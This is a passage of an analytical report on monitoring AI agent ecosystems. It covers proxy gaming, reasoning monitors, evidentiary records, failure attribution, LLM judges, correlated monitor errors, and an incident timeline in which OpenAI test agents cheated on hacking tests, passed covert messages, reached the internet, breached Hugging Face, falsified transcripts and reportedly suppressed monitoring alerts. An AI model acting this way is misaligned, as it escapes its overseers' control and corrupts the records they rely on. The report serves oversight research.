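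It may be better to choose indicators that are hard to manipulate. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who change their records to get a better credit score, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. Under their assumptions, doubling this cost halves how much the applicants' records shift in response to a given change in the scoring model. For shopping agents, completed payments are harder to fake than offers. But payments arrive later than offers, and monitoring only payments misses harm that occurs before a sale.

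Random audits avoid part of the conflict between secrecy and predictability. A regulator can announce that it will investigate 2% of purchases in detail without revealing which ones. If a shop gains $100 by hiding a violation, and an audit always finds it, any penalty above $5,000 makes hiding it unprofitable on average. Audits can also show when the monitor has stopped working, as the hidden tests did for written reasoning. If the monitor flags 1% of purchases but an audit of 1,000 random purchases finds violations in 5%, the true rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and the monitor is missing most violations.

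Random audits cost money because each one has to establish what happened without relying on the monitor. At $200 each, 1,000 audits cost $200,000. Random audits are also poor at finding rare harms. If one purchase in 100,000 involves a serious violation, 1,000 audits have a 99% chance of finding none. Auditors need access to the purchases, so firms that have moved beyond the regulator's reach escape the audits as well.

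For written reasoning, the usual precaution is to keep the monitor's signals out of training, but the developer then loses a direct way to correct the misbehaviour the monitor finds. The precaution also doesn't remove indirect pressure. Training for brevity weakened the signal without involving a monitor. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it is using the signal to select a model even though it kept the signal out of training.

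Anwar and colleagues propose an extra training stage that makes reasoning more informative without using a monitor's feedback. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning. Training rewards reasoning if its answer is more probable after it than on average across all the reasoning texts. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reasoning carries log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of information about it. If the answer is equally likely after any of the texts, the reasoning carries none. A second term penalises the model for changing which answers follow a given text, which discourages it from giving its words a private meaning.

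In the programming experiment, this raised the share of hacks that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms on the other programs rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of programs that were hacks fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. Together, these changes cut undetected hacks per 1,000 programs from about 851 to 167. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since the lower rate of hacking would have cut the number to about 262 even at the old detection rate. Without the second term, the monitor caught more than half of the hacks but raised false alarms on a fifth of the other programs.

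The method gives up some of the savings from shorter reasoning. On the science questions, one version recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning. Their method also depends on developers choosing to use it. To confirm which signals went into training, an outside regulator would need the developer's internal records, which few outsiders can inspect.

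## Whether the record captures the behaviour to be governed

Premise 5 requires the measured quantity to represent the conduct or harm at issue. It could fail even if an outside regulator received complete logs and no firm tried to game them, because the logs would contain prices, messages and tool calls, while the rules concern matters such as collusion, negligence and discrimination.

### From an event to a finding

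Suppose two shops charge $150 for the same car seat at 9:00 a.m., and by 9:05 both shops' pricing agents have raised the price to $165. The record of this event is whatever the logs contain, which is two prices, two times and perhaps the data each agent read beforehand. A monitor then uses the record to compute a proxy, such as how often the two shops change prices within five minutes of each other. The regulator wants a finding on whether the shops colluded.

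Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. It does not generally stop a shop from matching a rival's public price on its own initiative. At least four histories could lie behind the same two price changes:

- The wholesaler that supplies both shops raised its price by $15.
- One agent raised its price, and the other noticed and copied it.
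- The agents exchanged messages in which each offered to raise its price if the other did.
- The shops' owners agreed on $165 over dinner and typed it into their agents' instructions.

Passing on a cost or copying a price would normally be lawful, while the exchanged offers and the dinner probably would not be. The proxy has the same value in all four cases. Full message logs could reveal the exchange of offers, but they would show the dinner only as a new instruction in each log. Lawyers also disagree about whether agents break the law when they learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, so even a complete account of what happened would not settle the question.

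Buyers pay $165 in every case, so the price is a better measure of what buyers lose than of what the shops did. A price cap would be easier to enforce than a ban on collusion, but it would treat shops that colluded the same as shops whose costs rose.

Proxies for the same idea can also contradict one another. Alsayed (2026) notes in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that different fairness metrics frequently support conflicting conclusions about the same model. Suppose 10% of payments from one group of buyers are fraudulent and 5% from another, and a payment service blocks exactly the fraudulent ones. The service is perfectly fair by a metric that compares error rates, because it makes no errors about either group. But it is unfair by a metric that compares how often each group is blocked, because it blocks the first group's payments at twice the rate of the second's. More data would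 not resolve this conflict, because the two metrics reflect different ideas of fairness.

### What a record must contain

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* proposes a test of whether a record can support a legal finding. A record "answers" a question if some procedure could work out the true answer from the record's content in every case the question covers. Under the paper's evidentiary-adequacy criterion, a record can do this only if it contains both a typing and the relation on which the finding depends. The typing assigns recorded events to legal categories, for example by marking a file as protected personal data. The relation might be that the text of a message came from that file.

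The criterion applies to yes-or-no findings about specific events. It does not cover fairness, robustness or other properties that require an evaluation or concern many cases at once. The paper explains why a bare log could not establish four findings. A bare log records which action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it.

| Finding | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|
| Protected data left a controlled environment | The legal category of the data; whether the channel led outside |
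| A person could have intervened | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how much time they had |
| An information barrier held | Whether the material one side received derived from what the other side read |
| An agent's delegated authority was valid when it acted | Whether someone had granted, limited or revoked the authority by that moment |

The information barrier is the clearest example. One agent in a company may be permitted to read confidential files about a deal, and another to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the files reaches the desk, and a list of the agents' actions looks the same either way. Proof that nobody has tampered with the list does not show whether a breach occurred. For the same reason, the paper argues that a firm could satisfy the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act and still have no evidence that effective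 human oversight was possible.

In the pricing case, the typing would identify the shops as competitors and their future prices as sensitive information. The relation would link one agent's new price to the other agent's message. With both, a regulator could establish that one agent had used the other's offer to set its price. Whether this amounts to an agreement would remain a legal judgement. The record would still not include the dinner, because the criterion covers only information that passes through instrumented channels.

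The paper claims only that typing and relation are necessary, since a record that has both can still be false or incomplete. Even this claim is nearly true by definition, because nobody can decide a question from a record that omits the deciding fact. The paper accepts that the criterion would be trivial if deployed records already met it. It proposes an experiment to test this, which nobody had run as of July 2026, in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one from bare logs, one from logs with provenance, and one from fully typed records.

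The paper's standard is also stricter than the one civil courts usually use. A record "answers" a question only if it allows the right answer in every case, whereas a civil court usually needs to decide only what is more likely than not. Suppose a log shows that one agent opened the deal files, another wrote to the trading desk a minute later, and the desk immediately bought shares in the target company. A court might infer a leak even though no one recorded where the message's content came from. So a bare log can contribute to a finding that it could not establish alone.

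Harm that occurs outside the system is harder to capture. Suppose the shopping agent buys a car seat that is too large for the child, and three months later the father brakes hard and the child is hurt. The agent's record could meet the criterion for the whole purchase, marking the child's weight as safety information and linking it to the choice of seat, but it would not include the injury.

The criterion gives the right result here, because a record cannot link the purchase to an event it does not contain. But the missing link is much harder to supply than in the paper's four examples. Software can log that a message drew on a file because it handles both, but it cannot log that the seat caused the injury, because that depends on what would have happened in a seat of the right size. Someone would have to join the order to medical records and evidence from the car, and an engineer would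 have to estimate the difference the seat made. The agent's log would show only which seat the agent chose and what information it had at the time.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Attribution needs a similar link between events, and researchers have tested how well language models can find it. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They call an action a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several actions qualify, they blame the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

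The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Both used GPT-4o, but the agent method gave it the whole log at once, while the step method gave it one step at a time. For the automatically generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, random guessing would have found the right step 19% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all the methods fell to almost zero.

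Later methods do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, train a filter on successful runs to pick out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. A language model examines those steps and their neighbours. On the same 184 failures, the best combination identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time. On the subset with longer logs, it found the right step in 31.0% of cases, up from 8.8% for the best of the original methods. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps on other data, using a model trained for the task. This progress is rapid and already useful to a developer looking for a bug, but a regulator deciding which firm should refund the father could not rely on a method that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

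Some of these errors occur because the record is incomplete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the original 184 failures cannot be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone, which are all those logs contain. They collected 220 new failures, recording the agents' inputs and configurations as well as their outputs. Their main method correctly identified the step responsible for the failure 30% of the time with the full record, compared with 17% from outputs alone. Letting the method re-run the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy to 33%.

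The two datasets also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang, Yin and colleagues blame the agent that invented the fact, provided that correcting it would have saved the task. The two rules lead to different labels for the same log and the same facts, and an accuracy score measures agreement with whichever rule the labellers followed. If the father's shopping agent ordered twice and the payment service failed to catch the duplicate, the law might divide the blame differently again.

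*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) examines which parts of a record matter by giving five leading models versions of the record with different parts removed. In most of its artificial failures, an early component selects a valid but wrong reference, as a shopping agent might select the product code of the wrong seat. Every later component then works correctly on the wrong item until a final check finds the mismatch.

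When the record contained only the fields that map directly onto two common telemetry standards, the models detected failures almost perfectly but located the origin at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always identified the place where the damage appeared instead. With the full record, they found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Hiding the content of decisions reduced this to zero for every model, and hiding the information about where references came from lowered it by 19 to 80 percentage points. Of the work so far, this comes closest to testing the criterion's claim about relations, although it concerns debugging and not legal findings. These failures were also artificial, and performance on them overstates what the models can do elsewhere. On the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same five models found the decisive step only 10% to 24%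 of the time, even with the content included.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of failures that had different origins but looked identical to the model. The only correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions told the models to do so when appropriate. On the more detailed of these records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Telling the models to rule out alternative origins first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on the other two. It also led GPT-5.6 Sol to decline 34% of the cases it could have answered, up from 24%. A monitor's confident attribution of a failure to one origin is therefore weak evidence that the record is sufficient to identify the origin.

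### What an AI judge has to be shown

Monitors increasingly use one language model to judge the output of another. If a shop's agent writes that only two seats are left, the claim is plausible, but the judging model can't determine from the message alone whether it is a lie, because that depends on the shop's actual stock.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by researchers at the company Hosho, measures how much a judge's ability to find errors depends on what the record includes. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant answered that it could not estimate this from the passages it had retrieved. A judge that received only this answer found no error in any of three attempts. When it also received the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

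The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Guessing would score 0.5, and the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Supplying the document made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

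Giving the judges relevant material mattered more than giving them a lot of it. In another test, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though it also raised some extra false alarms. Supplying a document that belonged to a different question increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help when a question had only one right answer.

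A poorly informed judge can also do damage if a system acts on its reports. In a test of instruction following, a model's responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, they met 87%. The judge had flagged many requirements that the responses already met, and the model broke them while revising.

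These results concern summaries, questions and formatting rules, so the effects may differ in size for agents that trade. The researchers report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, which is a reason to trust the measurements more than the theory behind them. But the basic limitation should hold for any judge, including one deciding whether the shop's agent lied about its stock.

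### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a judge with the right material makes some errors, and these matter more when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

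In general, if a share *π* of runs is harmful, and a detector flags a share *d* of the harmful runs and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the probability that an alert is real is

*dπ*/[*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

Catching every harmful run would raise the probability that an alert is real only from 0.89% to 0.99%, because nearly all alerts come from harmless runs. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 111,000.

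At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that many cybersecurity alerts are already false positives and that analysts routinely miss critical alerts. Reviewing agents can also require specialist knowledge. In their example of a bank that uses agents to take on clients, a reviewer would have to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory.

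A second check can remove most false alerts. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examines only the 10,090 alerts, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It keeps 81 of the 90 real alerts and only ten of the 10,000 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alerts are real. It also misses nine more harms, for a total of 19. Because the second check covers so few runs, it can use more computing per run. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged.

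All of this assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. Let *φ* be the correlation between their verdicts on harmless runs. The second detector repeats a share *f* + *φ*(1 − *f*) of the first one's false alarms. If their verdicts on harmful runs have the same correlation, the second detector confirms a share *d* + *φ*(1 − *d*) of the first one's real alerts.

| Correlation | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
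|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 81 | 110 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 1,009 | 8% |
| 0.39 | 85 | 3,906 | 2% |

A correlation of only 0.01 halves the share of alerts that are real. At a correlation of 0.39, a reviewer would still face nearly 4,000 alerts a day.

### Errors that AI monitors share

The last row of the table uses a correlation that researchers have observed, although on a different task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information as *k* correlated ones is roughly

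*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*],

which gives 2.18 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one item in the whole test should have fooled all nine.

More judges would not have helped much, because the formula approaches 1/*φ*, or about 2.6 judges here, as *k* grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for equally accurate, equally correlated judges. Errors were common on the nine-judge task, so the correlation between detectors of very rare harms could be quite different. Someone would have to measure it on harmless runs like those the detectors will examine.

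Using monitors built on models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them. This figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same cases, which is what matters for a yes-or-no verdict, where two wrong monitors always agree. The paper also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Upgrading both monitors could therefore reduce the errors each makes but make the second less useful for catching the first's remaining errors.

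The monitor may also make the same errors as the system it monitors. If Model A runs both the shopping agent and the monitor, a web page that causes the agent to misread the price may cause the monitor to misread it too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models weakens oversight for this kind of reason.

A different source of information is probably a better second check than another model with the same transcript. Two judges without the shop's stock records will both have to guess whether only two seats are left, however different their training. A query to the warehouse could settle the question, and any errors would have other causes, such as a miscounted shelf. Asking the father whether he wanted two seats would also provide information that the agent's log doesn't contain. A human reviewer who sees only the monitor's summary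 adds little independence, because the summary may leave out whatever the monitor missed.

### What imperfect proxies can still do

An alert that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still be very useful for deciding where to look. Reviewers who check the day's 10,090 alerts find 90 harmful runs. If they instead picked 10,090 of the day's 10 million runs at random, they would find a harmful one about every ten days. An alert can also justify a minor response, such as asking the father to confirm an order, but not freezing a shop's account, since more than 99% of the frozen accounts would belong to shops that had done nothing wrong.

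Proxies can also reveal trends, but counting alerts is not enough when the harm is rare. If the number of harmful runs doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the number of alerts would rise from 10,090 to 10,180. Chance alone moves the daily number of false alerts by about 100 in either direction. Averaging over several months would reduce that noise, but a slight change in the false alarm rate, from 0.100% to 0.101%, would add about as many alerts as the doubling did. If people reviewed the alerts, they would confirm 180 harmful runs a day instead of 90, a difference far too large to be chance. When a behaviour is common, the raw count may be enough. If 5% of runs had some property and the share doubled, the detector's alerts would rise from about 460,000 to 909,000, and false alerts would have little effect on the total.

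The attribution experiments contain a similar result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-crafted system caused the most failures, even though the methods were often wrong about individual failures. Individual errors partly cancel over many cases. This is modest evidence, because the system had only a few agents, and a method that always picked the web-browsing agent would have passed the same test. Still, a developer could reasonably start by improving that agent.

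A finding against one party is different because the errors do not cancel. Suppose investigations show that 60% of shops with synchronised prices have colluded. That would be a good reason to inspect all of them, and perhaps to change the rules for the whole market. But if a regulator fined every shop with synchronised prices, 40 of every 100 fines would fall on shops that had only followed a wholesaler or copied a public price. To distinguish these shops from the colluders, the regulator would need the agents' messages, the history of their instructions and, in the case of the dinner, a witness.

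## From detecting behaviour to governing it

Premise 6 requires findings to reach someone who can act on them in time. A regulator with good records and an accurate monitor could still fail to meet this requirement if nobody understands an alert, or if the person who understands it has no power to intervene. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are useful evidence because the companies involved have published accounts of who noticed what, and when.

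### Observation and the power to act

*The Two Boundaries*, by Alan McCann of the company Mashin, uses its distinction between observing and governing to argue that monitoring cannot replace governance. A monitor is separate from the system it follows, so it receives only what that system exposes.

McCann also argues that small gaps in monitoring matter more in longer tasks. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can affect the outside world, and each action takes a route at random. The chance that at least one of *n* actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

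The arithmetic is right, but an action that escapes the monitor may be harmless. At 99% coverage, a task of 1,000 actions has about ten unmonitored actions. If one unmonitored action in 10,000 does damage, the task has only a 0.1% chance of causing damage. Real agents also don't choose routes at random. An agent that uses only monitored tools takes no unmonitored actions, while one looking for a way around its controls may take an unmonitored route every time. The coverage figure is therefore a poor measure of how safe either agent is.

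McCann's alternative is a gate much like the control point that Romanchuk and Bondar propose. An agent's program can only issue a structured request, such as "pay this shop $150", which the gate carries out or refuses. In a small test, the checks added no noticeable delay, with a median time of 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without. But McCann accepts that most existing agent software would need rebuilding, that the gate would enforce a bad policy just as it would a good one, and that the analysis doesn't cover how populations of agents interact.

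One reply is that a monitor combined with a power to block is part of governance. McCann's definition already allows for this, so that part of the disagreement is about words. A more substantial reply is that monitoring can govern firms without blocking anything if penalties follow. Drivers slow down for speed cameras because they expect fines, and firms that deploy agents can anticipate fines in the same way. This works less well when the harm is irreversible or when the firm did not expect its agents to misbehave.

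Gates also fail, so someone has to notice when they do. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep agents off the internet, but in July 2026 the agents got out.

### Where the time goes

The delay between the start of a harmful behaviour and its end has four parts. *Detection* lasts until a person or program registers something unusual. *Interpretation* lasts until somebody understands what it means. *Notification* lasts until someone with the power to respond learns of it, and *action* lasts until the behaviour stops. The parts can overlap, for example when a manager hears of an alert before anyone has explained it.

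Suppose a flaw in Model A disables fraud checks at many payment services and costs buyers $10,000 an hour. A detector raises an alert after two hours. Analysts take 30 hours to trace the problem to Model A, their warning takes 12 hours to reach the right person at the developer, and the fix takes four. By then the flaw has lasted 48 hours and cost buyers $480,000. Halving the detection time would save $10,000, while halving the time analysts take to trace the problem would save $150,000.

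Much of the technical work on monitoring aims to improve detection, but the best place to spend money depends on which part of the delay is longest. In the best-documented incident so far, interpretation took the longest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, required the agents to exploit flaws in software, and many of them tried to cheat. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

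The agents were supposed to work alone, but they left one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The table follows the dates in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the package server | Other agents find such messages the next day |
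| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team observes the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The server has failed after heavy use by agents | Responders find an unauthorised administrator account, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
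| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents start a new message board on the rebuilt server | OpenAI does not yet respond |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the attacker |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face tells the public | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents make unusual requests inside OpenAI's systems | A security tool raises an alert, which nobody yet connects to Hugging Face |
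| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | The two companies compare records and identify the source |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July. Finding the source took only a day from the last alert. But nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems, 23 since responders first traced an alert to the message board, and 55 since an internal team had observed the agents using the board. Measuring only from the last alert would make a company's response look very fast because it would leave out these earlier periods.

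#### Understanding came last

Detection worked on 27 June. The tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board. They also reached people who could advise on stopping the test, and those people decided it could continue.

On 5 July, the evidence was much stronger, and OpenAI responded within a day by rebuilding the server and restricting what agents could do there. However, OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The repairs addressed the compromised server but not the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate, and the agents found another way soon after the tests resumed.

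The test itself probably made the activity harder to interpret. As the California broadcaster KQED notes, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company. During a hacking test, signs of hacking can easily look like a test that is going well. To recognise the problem, a responder had to know which activity was permitted, and a network alert doesn't show that.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But the signals also look clearer now than they were at the time. An incident timeline includes the alerts that turned out to matter and omits irrelevant ones from the same weeks, so it cannot show how much the 27 June alert stood out.

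#### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, though such work usually takes days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

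On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven the attack. Its own logs were enough to close the vulnerability and replace stolen credentials, but not to identify the attacker. Hugging Face could identify the attacker only on 20 July, when OpenAI sent it credentials found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account the agents had used for storage.

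Nobody had designed these records to fit together. The match depended on the agents reusing one account and on OpenAI getting in touch. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it. If OpenAI's tool had not raised a separate alert on 19 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

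#### The message board as a record

The clearest evidence of collective behaviour was the message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At one point on 11 July, around 60% of the material on the board concerned the attack. Even a rough summary of topics would probably have revealed this.

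At the time, OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding, not in research tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident, and it has not reported how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same weeks. An alert did reach the right people on 27 June, but the test continued.

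The volume of records also created work. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records, but investigators cannot assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

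METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of who noticed what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

#### A different default

Since the incident, OpenAI has set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors identifying concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered.

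The change of default may matter more than the faster alerts. In June, responders who understood only part of the situation let the test continue; under the new rule, they should pause it. But pauses delay research. If twenty severe alerts arrived each week and half took more than 30 minutes to resolve, work would stop ten times a week, and responders would come under pressure to call alerts false.

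Monitors may also become less reliable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites two later OpenAI publications in the lawsuit. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A 30-minute target doesn't help if no alert is sent, so the alerting system needs protection from the agents it monitors.

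### A campaign that a provider stopped

Anthropic had more success in 2025. In mid-September, it detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November.

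The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The response came too late for those few but probably protected others. It worked largely because Anthropic had the logs, the staff to interpret them and the power to close the accounts without any other company's agreement.

OpenAI had the same advantages in July 2026, so they are not sufficient. One difference is that Anthropic's investigators were looking at outsiders with no legitimate reason to attack anyone, while OpenAI's responders were looking at their own company's test. The comparison is imperfect because the date Anthropic gave for detecting the campaign doesn't establish how long the attackers had already been active. Some security researchers also complained that the public report contained too little technical detail for others to check it.

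When a provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one. The provider can therefore stop an act without much reducing the risk across the ecosystem, unless it shares what it has learned with others that can also act.

### The comparison with financial markets

People who want to monitor the whole ecosystem often look to finance, where regulators already supervise automated systems that trade with one another in milliseconds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announces proposals from a 2026 workshop held with the Brookings Institution. It calls for continuous monitoring and automated containment that can respond at the speed of AI systems, and names financial markets among the fields to learn from. The best-known test of those markets is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

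That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, to about 9% below its opening level, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and its price stabilised soon afterwards. But many individual shares continued to trade at absurd prices, some as low as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

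The five-second pause did not depend on knowing what had caused the crash. Working that out took far longer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint report on 30 September, almost five months later, and it centred on one large investor's automated sale of index futures. In 2015, prosecutors charged a London-based trader with contributing to the crash through orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

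Regulators acted before they had a full explanation. By June 2010, they had approved a trial rule for several hundred large companies that paused trading in a company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.

Better records took much longer. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a Consolidated Audit Trail to record every order in American shares and options, from its origin to its execution or cancellation. It approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began submitting data in 2020. Because firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report each day's events, the system can help investigators reconstruct a crash but cannot stop one.

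This suggests that a simple emergency brake does not require a complete record of the ecosystem. However, it depends on other conditions that AI ecosystems mostly lack.

| Condition | American stock markets | AI ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Registered parties | Brokers must register before trading for customers | Almost anyone can run an agent |
| Common identifiers | The audit trail links orders to firms and customers | Agent IDs are mostly voluntary |
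| Common clocks and formats | Most firms must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of a national standard and report in a set format | Firms keep logs in their own ways |
| A place to halt activity | Exchanges can pause one share or the whole market | Each provider or platform can stop only its own systems |
| A way to undo damage | Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades | Firms can refund payments but cannot recall leaked data |

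These conditions can be missing even inside one company. OpenAI had given many test agents the same credential for the package server, so a record of its use could not by itself identify the agent responsible. OpenAI removed the shared credential in July and is now developing a circuit breaker to halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work.

A stock exchange also has prices, which everyone accepts as a relevant measure. A 10% fall in a share's price means roughly the same thing whichever firm is selling. The AI ecosystem has no equivalent measure. A surge in messages between agents could be an attack or a successful product launch, and no price would have reflected the goal of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

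The comparison is most useful for parts of the ecosystem that already resemble an exchange. Payment networks have identifiable members, use common formats, and can delay and often reverse a transaction. A rule that automatically slowed agents' payments during an abnormal surge could work there without agreement on how to monitor the rest of the internet. Such a rule would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which required no payments between the two companies.

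### What authorities can demand

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. "Where relevant", this must include an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. For example, if an agent that screens job applicants dealt with applicants' own agents, its provider might have to study how the agents affected each other.

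The provider does the analysis. It can use data from its deployers and other sources, but the article gives it no right to other firms' logs. Even if twenty providers all complied, there might still be nobody to compare their results. A shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

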